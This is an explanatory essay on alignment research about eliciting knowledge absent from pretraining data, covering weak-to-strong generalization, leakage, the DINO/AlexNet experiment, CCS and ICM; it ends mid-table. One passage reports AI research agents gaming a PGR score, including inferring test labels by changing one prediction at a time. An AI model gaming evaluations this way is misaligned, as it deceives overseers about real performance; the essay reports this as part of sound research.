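# Using self-supervised learning to draw out superhuman knowledge that the pretraining data do not contain

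## What it means for knowledge to be absent from the training data

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text that people wrote. Researchers have many techniques for extracting that knowledge in a usable form, but they have mostly tested them on questions whose answers people already know, often questions that appear in the training text. It is much less clear how well these techniques work for knowledge that nobody has written down. Self-supervised learning is the obvious candidate there because it needs no human labels, which nobody could supply. Whether it works depends a good deal on what "absent from the data" means, and people use the phrase for several different situations.

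### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the "weights") that turns an input into a prediction. Training adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is inaccurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers do this in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model in pretraining predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. This is self-supervised in the sense that the passage already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. The term "self-supervised" also covers training on a signal that a model generates from its own outputs, such as a reward for giving the same answer several times.

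Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers that are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from a verifier, a program that runs the code or checks the sum without human judgement. Prompting avoids the compute of further training by leaving the weights unchanged and putting instructions, or a few solved examples, before the question.

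### The leakage problem

Much of this further training relies on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) considers the case where people cannot. If a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, no reviewer can reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. People cannot write reliable labels for knowledge they lack, and a model trained on unreliable labels may learn the mistakes in them. Burns and colleagues hoped that the labels would not have to teach the model anything. If a strong model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, even poor labels might be enough to bring it out.

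"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested the idea by analogy because no superhuman model was available. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and a much larger one, up to GPT-4, for the superhuman student. The student learned from the small model's labels and usually outperformed it, a result called weak-to-strong generalization.

Burns and colleagues pointed out a flaw in their own analogy, which they called pretraining leakage. One of their test tasks, SciQ, consists of simple science questions. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly included similar questions with answers, from forums and elsewhere, so the student had already been trained on examples of human-level performance before the weak supervisor supplied any labels. A future model's most important knowledge might instead come from self-supervised learning or reinforcement learning, with no human performance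 to imitate, and so not appear in any text.

Burns and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they did not test, that capabilities a model could have observed in its pretraining data should be easier to elicit than ones it never observed. A partial explanation is that a base model continues text the way similar text usually continues. A science question followed by its correct answer is ordinary text, but the pretraining data contain nothing comparable for an answer that no human author could have written.

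The same reasoning led them to conjecture that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles something likely to appear in the pretraining data. On seven of their language tasks, a prompt with five solved examples was competitive with fine-tuning when the model was large enough. If the conjecture is right, this may show only that the tasks were familiar, rather than that a large model's knowledge is easy to elicit. They left the conjecture for later work, but they ran one small experiment on image models pretrained without labels.

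Leakage is also hard to remove by filtering. Olmo 3's developers publish the language model's training data and tried hard to remove test questions from it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that reworded benchmark questions were still widespread in that data. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning on such rewordings raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a comparison benchmark stayed flat. These experiments measured test scores and did not directly study weak supervision, but they are a reason to doubt an unsupported claim that a task "was not in the data". It is safer to build the task, or the whole training set, so that overlap cannot occur.

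### Stated, implicit, latent, absent

Some knowledge is *stated* in the data, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning before the answer, they failed to recall 25–33% of them. A model can therefore fail on a fact that its training text stated, so the failure alone does not show that the fact is absent from the training data.

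Knowledge is *implicit* when no document states it but the documents together entail it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on nothing but distances from "City 50337" to other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away so that no near neighbour would reveal the answer. The model could then identify the city as Paris. It answered questions about the city's name, country and food well above the baseline, without writing out any reasoning. Putting up to 200 of the same documents into the prompt essentially failed, which suggests that the model made the inference during training. However, the tasks were chosen to demonstrate the effect, which was unreliable for smaller models and more complex structures. The inference also relied on geography that the model had learned in pretraining.

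*Latent* knowledge is encoded in a model's internal representations but doesn't appear in its ordinary outputs, as when a model encodes who wrote a certain book but never names the author. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models for such knowledge with about 1,700 factual questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. On average, the classifier found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output probabilities, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

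The classifier learned from questions with known answers, so this is not a method for finding knowledge that people lack. The facts (spouses, authors, record labels, manufacturers) came from a public database, so the pretraining text had probably stated many of them. Whether knowledge is latent depends on how well the model can access it, and both stated and implicit knowledge can be latent. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much apparently hidden knowledge is ordinary knowledge that the right prompt would elicit. Burns and colleagues use "latent" more loosely, for anything a model learned to do without observing people do it.

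That leaves knowledge that is *absent* altogether. The result of an experiment that nobody has run is absent, and reasoning about existing text can't reliably supply it, so someone has to run the experiment. The proof of an unproved theorem is also absent, but the axioms are in textbooks and only the derivation is missing.

The proof can reasonably be called absent even though the axioms entail it. In classical information theory, a deterministic calculation cannot add information to its input. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this holds for an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real observer has. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, and for such an observer computation does create usable information. They cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started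 with the rules and no human games and reached superhuman strength. The rules of chess fit on a page, and AlphaZero appears to have learned much that they do not state.

If this is right, no sharp line separates implicit from absent knowledge. Every theorem, for example, is implicit in its axioms, since it can be derived from them with enough computation. In practice, knowledge counts as absent if ordinary training on the text will not extract it, so the boundary moves as models and training methods improve.

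### Superhuman performance on well-covered tasks

Knowledge can be superhuman without being absent from the training data. One example comes from *unsupervised elicitation*, the practice of bringing out a model's knowledge without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that pretrained models are strongly superhuman at guessing a blogger's gender from a post. Everything the task requires is implicit in their training text, because the web holds an enormous number of posts by people who mention somewhere whether they are men or women. A model has absorbed the statistical regularities across all of that text, while no person has read more than a small fraction of it. The model's knowledge is superhuman only because people are bad at combining so much weak evidence.

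Human labels for the task are poor, so it reproduces one half of the worry in Burns and colleagues, that supervisors may be unreliable. Neither prompting with those weak labels nor commercial post-training brought out everything the pretrained models could do. The task does not reproduce the other half, because the relevant evidence was in the training text. Success on it therefore suggests that a method can cope with unreliable supervisors, but gives little evidence that it can draw out knowledge that no text contains.

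A model can also lack a skill that is not superhuman. For example, a child with a pencil could take a string of five digits, move the first digit to the end, then add three to the new first digit, dropping any carry. The next experiment shows that small language models can fail completely at chains of such steps.

### Elicitation and creation

Training can improve a model by bringing out an ability it already had or by giving it a new one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish the two using a model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. *Elicitation* makes behaviours inside that set more reliable, while *capability creation* changes the set so that the model can do what it previously could not practically do.

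The definition depends on the word "practically", because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of words, including a correct proof of any theorem short enough to write down. If any nonzero probability counted as having a capability, no capability would ever be new. Li and Liu sort behaviours by how hard they are to reach. Some appear reliably on the first attempt. Others are rare but appear with enough sampling, which researchers measure with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training that stays close to the base model can make these rare successes common, and Li and Liu count this as elicitation even though test scores may rise dramatically. Harder behaviours lie behind a barrier, a long run of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Crossing it takes search, tools, feedback from an environment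 or checks on partial solutions. Behaviours that these methods can't reach require new information or a different learning process.

On this view, which seems right, the name of a training method doesn't determine whether it adds a capability. Reinforcement learning may only amplify what a base model already does occasionally, while plain fine-tuning can add a capability if its examples come from a stronger model or a long search. The definition's weakness is that it depends on a budget, and Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator. A lab that draws a million samples will find more behaviours already present than a lab that draws ten.

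Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, uses digit strings to show how hard it is to define the absence of knowledge. Qu trained three small models on two operations, rotating the string and adding three to its first digit, until each model performed either one almost perfectly. When tested on chains of two to four operations, none of the models solved any of the 150 problems, with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for completely correct solutions. Two models stayed at zero, and the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached about 48%.

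Before reinforcement learning, Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough to build on, although the test results made the ability look entirely new. The two models that had stayed at zero improved after a small amount of direct instruction. After 100 worked examples of chained operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of problems per attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. These are toy tasks and very small models, but in other settings too, a score of zero on a test set does not establish that a behaviour is out of reach.

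Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make the general point that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical from behaviour alone. Their proposal is to measure how much a model has to absorb in order to improve. Go through the training examples in order, and record the model's error on each label before it learns from that example. From each figure subtract the average error of the finished model on fresh examples, and add up the differences:

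$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on the label $y_i$ for the input $x_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ denotes the weights before example $i$, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average error. The total, which converts to bits, estimates how much generally useful information training added to the weights. The total should be small if the capability was already in the weights.

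Experiments support this. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap. These results give some reason to hope that weak labels will be enough, since so little information need not contain much expertise. But the measure requires correct labels for both the training examples and the final test. It can distinguish elicitation from teaching on tasks that people have already mastered, which are also the tasks where leakage is most likely.

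### Salience

Without correct labels, something else has to single out the desired concept from the others that fit the same data. *Salience* is the usual word for how readily a model picks out one such concept over the others. Burns and colleagues suspected that elicitation works when the desired concept is salient inside the model, though they listed a good definition of salience among the open problems. They also noted that elicitation could fail because a model that has read a great deal of human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say. Given human labels, it may learn to reproduce human judgement, including its errors, instead of revealing what it knows beyond that.

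*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task designed to be impossible for its label-free method. The experimenters paired poems so that exactly one in each pair mentioned the sun, and they always counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, as expected, because the model could not have found the experimenters' arbitrary preference in what it already knew.

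A method that settles confidently on the wrong concept is more worrying. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes datasets in which some feature other than truth is highly salient. Every prompting and probing method it tested performed worse on them, and it concludes that earlier tests, on tidier data, may have been too optimistic. In real use there would be no true labels to compare with, so such a failure could pass unnoticed. Knowledge that appears in no text seems especially vulnerable to this failure. People write constantly about whether a review is favourable or a claim is true, so we would expect a model trained on their writing to represent those concepts prominently, but we have no such reason to expect this for a concept that nobody has written about.

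## A weak labeller and an image model that never saw a label

Burns and colleagues' small image experiment is the only one in their paper where the stronger model had not seen the task during pretraining. It has the same design and measure of success as their language experiments.

### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns and colleagues train three models for each task. They fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset. The supervisor then predicts labels for the other half, and a large pretrained model, the student, trains on those predictions, mistakes included. They also train another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy's score, called the ceiling, estimates how well the large model could do with perfect supervision.

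*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, writes it as

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, because it has learned the supervisor's mistakes too.

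On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. The method did much worse at reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer), where the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

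EleutherAI used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. The confidence term helped on 16 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. So the basic effect replicates well, but the large improvements replicate less well, at least at this scale. All of these are language tasks of the kind that web text covers, so pretraining leakage could have made any of them easier.

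### How DINO learns from unlabelled images

Burns and colleagues used DINO to get a student without that advantage. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO as a method for training image models without labels. Its training signal comes from the fact that two pieces of one photograph usually show the same thing.

DINO keeps two copies of a network. Caron and colleagues call them student and teacher, but neither is the student or the supervisor of the weak-to-strong setup, so "trained copy" and "averaged copy" are less confusing here. For each photograph, the program cuts out two large crops, each typically covering more than half of the picture, and several small ones. It also distorts the colours and blurs some of the crops. The averaged copy receives only the large crops, while the trained copy receives all of them.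 Each copy turns a crop into a probability distribution over a fixed number of categories, which have no names and no meaning assigned in advance. Training then adjusts the trained copy so that its distribution for one crop matches the averaged copy's distribution for a different crop of the same photograph:

$$L(\theta_s)=\sum_{a\in G}\ \sum_{b\in V,\ b\neq a} H\big(P_t(a),P_s(b)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss that training reduces, $\theta_s$ is the trained copy's weights, $V$ is the set of all crops, and $G$ contains just the two large ones. The outputs of the trained and averaged copies are $P_s$ and $P_t$, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the second distribution gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under the first. If a small crop shows only a dog's ear, the trained copy has to match the averaged copy's output for most of the dog. Colour and blur are poor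 guides because the program has scrambled them, so the network does better if it represents what kind of thing the ear belongs to.

The averaged copy does not learn from the loss directly. After each step its weights move slightly towards those of the trained copy:

$$\theta_t\leftarrow\lambda\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training. Caron and colleagues found that this running average performed better than the trained copy throughout, so it always offered slightly better targets than the trained copy could produce itself. When they simply copied the weights across at each step, training failed.

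If both copies gave the same output for every image, they would always agree but would have learned nothing. DINO prevents this with two adjustments to the averaged copy's output. "Centering" subtracts a running mean so that no single category can dominate, but on its own it pushes the output towards equal probability for every category. "Sharpening" has the opposite effect because it exaggerates the differences between categories, so using both keeps the training stable.

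After training, researchers discard the nameless categories and keep the network's internal features, the list of numbers that it computes for each image. Images with similar content tend to have similar features. Caron and colleagues therefore classified new images by a vote among the labelled images with the most similar features, with no further training. A small model got 78.3% right on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

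### AlexNet as the supervisor

The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It classifies 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Burns and colleagues had it label images from ImageNet's validation set. They used 40,000 to train the students, about 40 per category, and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

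The students were two DINO models. One was a ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, and the other was a ViT-B/8, a larger vision transformer. Both stayed frozen, and only a linear probe learned from AlexNet's labels. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features for each category and picks the category with the highest sum.

With AlexNet's labels, the ResNet-50 student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7% with correct labels. ViT-B/8 reached 64.2%, against 74.9%. The PGRs are therefore

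$$\frac{60.7-56.6}{63.7-56.6}=\frac{4.1}{7.1}\approx 58\%,\qquad \frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6}=\frac{7.6}{18.3}\approx 42\%$$

Both students outperformed their supervisor, although neither was pretrained with labels. Prompting could not have produced this result, because a DINO model takes no instructions and has not learned names for what is in the images.

ViT-B/8 gained more accuracy than ResNet-50 but recovered a smaller share of its gap. This is discouraging if it means that stronger models leave more of their knowledge unused. Burns and colleagues found the same pattern on chess puzzles, but on their language tasks larger students recovered more. Two image models of different designs are too few to show which pattern is general, particularly as their probes also trained for different lengths of time (20 passes over the data for ResNet-50 and 5 for ViT-B/8).

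The comparison also depends on the choice of ceiling. Caron and colleagues trained linear probes on the same kinds of DINO model with the full labelled training set, well over a million images, and reached 75.3% for ResNet-50 and 80.1% for ViT-B/8. Against those ceilings, the ResNet-50 student recovered about 22% of the gap and the ViT-B/8 student about 32%, which reverses their order. The students had only 40,000 labels, so the comparison is not like for like, but it is a reason not to read much into the 58% and 42%.

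*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) repeated the experiment but replaced the classifier on top of the frozen features with a weighted mixture of 100 simple classifiers. Its ViT-B/8 student was more accurate than the original, so some of the missing performance was probably due to how Burns and colleagues trained the probe rather than to a lack of knowledge in DINO.

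### Why the student beats its labels

Mulgund and Pabbaraju also found that students became more accurate as their predictions moved further from AlexNet's labels. This makes sense if the students mostly disagree with AlexNet where AlexNet is wrong, but we still need to explain why they would.

Other experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest an answer. In one, they built the supervisor from a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes. The student barely improved on the supervisor. They then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random, so the mistakes had no pattern to learn, and the student did far better than its labels. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made copying trivial, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

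The same reasoning plausibly applies to the image models, although Burns and colleagues did not test it on them. The probe can only use DINO's features. Suppose AlexNet mislabels some cats because of the texture of the carpet. If DINO's features don't encode the carpet, those mistakes act like random noise in the probe's training labels, and the other cat images partly cancel them out.

DINO is an unusually favourable student because it was pretrained without human judgements, so it has no ready-made representation of human error, which a language model might have. The experiment removes pretraining leakage, but it does not reproduce the risk that a student learns to imitate human error.

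### What people had already supplied

The categories in ImageNet are human concepts, and people can recognise most of them at a glance, so DINO's latent knowledge of them was not superhuman. It was also not entirely absent from the data, because the pixels contained the regularities that distinguish a cat from a bus.

The weak labels were also necessary. DINO's features support many ways of dividing up photographs, such as by species, setting or camera angle, but they don't indicate which one a user wants. AlexNet's labels specified one division and named its categories. AlexNet could provide them only because it had learned from human labels. There is no such labeller, even a weak one, for a concept that nobody has.

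A less obvious problem is that the choice of unlabelled images carried information about the categories. Caron and colleagues pretrained DINO on ImageNet with the labels removed, but ImageNet's creators had collected its photographs category by category. Many of the photographs also show one main object, which suits a method that assumes two crops of an image show the same thing. That assumption can fail in a street scene, where one crop might contain a bus and another a tree.

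Labels may also have influenced the method. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes DINO's successor, notes that researchers developed most self-supervised image methods using accuracy on ImageNet's validation set as a debugging signal. Burns and colleagues used the same images to train and test their probes. No label changed DINO's weights directly, but labels probably helped researchers decide which version of self-supervised training to keep.

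A stricter experiment would start from images that nobody had sorted. This looks feasible, since self-supervised training needs no captions or other metadata, and *DINOv3* (2025) names the ability to use massive raw image collections as one of its main advantages. The AlexNet experiment shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen any example of the task being done. This answers the leakage objection, though only for categories that people had already chosen.

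### Two self-supervised additions for language models

Burns and colleagues also tried self-supervised learning in their language experiments. Their first idea was to make the task more salient to the student before it saw any weak labels. Other researchers had found that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent prominently whether a review was favourable. Similarly, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of every reply in the conversations from their reward-modelling dataset, ignoring which replies people had preferred. They call this generative fine-tuning.

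It raised PGR by approximately 10–20%, presumably percentage points, since the usual figure was only about 10%. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so a better model alone doesn't explain the gain. When they also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached roughly 30–40%, but they found that moment by checking against the correct labels, which a real user would not have.

The replies may have leaked information, because some came from people or stronger models. The student was therefore trained on examples of good performance, much as it is in pretraining. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work collect replies only from weaker models. Until someone does that, the result is weak evidence that self-supervised training can bring out a concept absent from the text.

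Their second idea came directly from methods like DINO, with a rephrased question playing roughly the role of a second crop of a photograph. They had the student rephrase each question, then penalised it for giving different predictions for the two versions. This did not help at all on a selection of language datasets.

They did not tune the method carefully, so the failure isn't conclusive. It may have failed because pretraining has already exposed a large language model to most ideas in many different wordings, so requiring consistency across wordings afterwards may add little. DINO, by contrast, builds its features from scratch by matching crops. Consistency between *different* questions, such as a statement and its negation, is a stronger requirement, and some methods use it in place of weak labels.

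### How much pretraining the effect needs

If the student's advantage comes from what it learned in pretraining, a model that has hardly been pretrained should lack it. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with copies of two language models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Smaller models with about a billion parameters supplied the weak labels. The models had to judge which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless.

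Weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed for roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia. After that, the students began to overtake their supervisors, improved for a while and levelled off. Students did better when a linear probe trained on correct labels could predict the right answer from the pretrained model's final layer. Over the first 50 copies, the probe's accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and the task. Yao and colleagues argue that probe accuracy predicts the students' success better than the model's ordinary evaluation loss does. This was clearly true for Pythia, but for OLMo on helpfulness the two predicted success about equally well. Almost everything about a model improves early in pretraining, so a correlation over that period is not strong evidence of a cause.

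Their theoretical model comes closer to the DINO experiment than their language tasks do, because its version of pretraining involves no examples of the task. The inputs are random vectors with $d$ dimensions, which vary more along one direction, $v$, than along any other. The correct label depends on the position of the input along another direction, $v_*$. "Pretraining" consists of finding the direction of greatest variation in unlabelled inputs, by a standard technique called principal component analysis, and the student starts from there. How much this helps depends on the alignment between the two directions,

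$$\rho=|v^{\top}v_*|$$

A student that starts in a random direction has a correlation with $v_*$ of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which approaches zero as $d$ grows. Yao and colleagues show that, for sufficiently difficult concepts, this student learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If $\rho$ is large enough, the student starts close enough to the truth that weak labels move it closer, until the supervisor's systematic errors stop its progress. In their simulations, the student beat its supervisor only when $\rho$ was above a threshold.

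This makes the worry about ImageNet more precise. In the model, unlabelled data help only if their dominant structure matches the concept someone later wants. Photographs collected by category almost certainly meet this condition for those categories. It is unknown whether the condition holds for superhuman knowledge, and the theorem assumes it.

Yao and colleagues concede that real pretraining is far more complicated than finding one direction. They also discuss several theoretical papers in which a student outperforms its supervisor without pretraining, for example because it is larger and stops training early. Their claim that pretraining is essential is therefore about large language models in practice. Their experiments also can't separate the effect of leakage from that of better general representations. Pythia and OLMo were trained on human text full of helpful and unhelpful replies,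 and later checkpoints were trained on more of it as well as having better representations. The DINO result suggests that good representations can be enough.

### AI agents working on the problem

The largest recent improvement in PGR came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to invent better training methods. The agents wrote and ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions to a server for a PGR score. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

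The main task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best PGR they got was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

One method, with a PGR of 0.93, made surprisingly little use of the supervisor. It searched the student's internal activity for a direction that behaved consistently when the two replies swapped places. It then used the weak labels to decide which end of that direction meant "better" and to choose which examples to emphasise in further training. The student apparently already had most of what it needed for this task, and the older methods failed to draw it out.

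The methods did not all transfer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one, used without modification, scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a percentage point, within the noise. They suspect that they elicited the larger model's judgements badly, because they tried only a simple choice between A and B, but they also note that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of particular models and datasets.

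The agents also exploited the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so even without cheating, the score of 0.97 partly reflects repeated feedback from the test set. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence than that score that the best method works.

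Wen and colleagues took care that the student could not solve these tasks just by memorising its pretraining data. But the tasks come from public collections of chat preferences, competition mathematics and programming exercises, and the pretraining data very probably contained a lot of similar material, so none of the tasks avoids the kind of leakage that matters here. The agents have shown that much better elicitation is possible for knowledge of this kind, but nobody seems to have tried their methods on a student like DINO, for which the task would be new.

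The agents' success also depended on the PGR, which they used to decide what to try next. Calculating it requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to grade the student. EleutherAI similarly notes that even if a superhuman student happens to generalise as intended, people would need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm it. For knowledge that no person has, researchers could run the same training methods but could not calculate the PGR.

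## Labels that a language model makes for itself

DINO's features did not indicate which categories a user wanted, so they needed AlexNet's labels. A language model may not need a labeller. Its pretraining text is full of words such as "true", "correct" and "harmless", so it may already represent those concepts. Logic also limits how those concepts can apply. For example, a claim and its negation can't both be true. Two methods use such limits in place of weak labels.

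### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. CCS was meant to find what a model represents as true, even if human text or human ratings have taught the model to repeat people's errors. It therefore uses the model's activations (the numbers that the network computes while processing a text) rather than its outputs.

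CCS starts from yes-no questions without answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" It writes out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the language model's activations at the end of each version. One version is true and the other false, but they also differ more obviously in their last word. To remove the difference due to the last word, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions.

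A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the statement is true. If $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are the probabilities for the two versions of question $i$, training adjusts the probe to reduce

$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8, which would make both answers probably true, give 1.13. The confidence loss would not work alone, since a probe could minimize it by giving every statement a probability of 0.

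The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a consistent probe has the same loss when true and false are swapped. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, which uses a small amount of information from the correct labels. They also describe a way to avoid using the labels in principle.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. Putting several wrongly answered questions first, to mislead the models, reduced the accuracy of one of them, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed at about 83%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may have hurt the model just by being unusual.

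They also found that truth was easy to locate without the CCS loss. They took the difference between the two activations for each question and found the direction in which these differences varied most. That direction alone gave 70.1% accuracy. In the theoretical model of Yao and colleagues, unlabelled data help when their dominant structure matches the desired concept, as it roughly did here.

However, people already knew the answers to all these questions. Burns suggested in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, that it may be possible to recover superhuman beliefs from a network's representations, but the experiments did not test this. CCS also requires the model to be evaluating the truth of what it processes, and it is unclear when models do so. Other prominent features can satisfy the same logical constraints as truth, so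 the probe may find one of them instead.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM adds the requirement that the model can predict each label from all the others, which is harder to satisfy by accident. It searches for a set of labels that meets this requirement, then trains the model on that set.

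Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, usually "True" or "False". The *mutual predictability* of the set is

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)=\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the pretrained model's probability. To compute one term, the program puts all the other examples and their labels into a prompt, adds $x_i$ at the end and records the probability that the model gives to $y_i$. The sum is high when the labels appear to follow a single rule that the model can pick up and apply.

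Labelling everything "True" also makes the labels easy to predict, because a model that has just processed a hundred "True"s will expect another. The second part of the score therefore counts contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D)=\sum_i\sum_j c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j)$$

with $c$ equal to 1 if two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The rules are simple. Two solutions to a maths problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and reply A can't be better than reply B if B is better than A. The full score is

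$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes reduce it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

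(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without doing the task.) Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, as do 3 and 4. The paper gives no probabilities, so the ones below are invented. The example uses natural logarithms and $\alpha=1$ to keep the numbers small.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
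|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.2 | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

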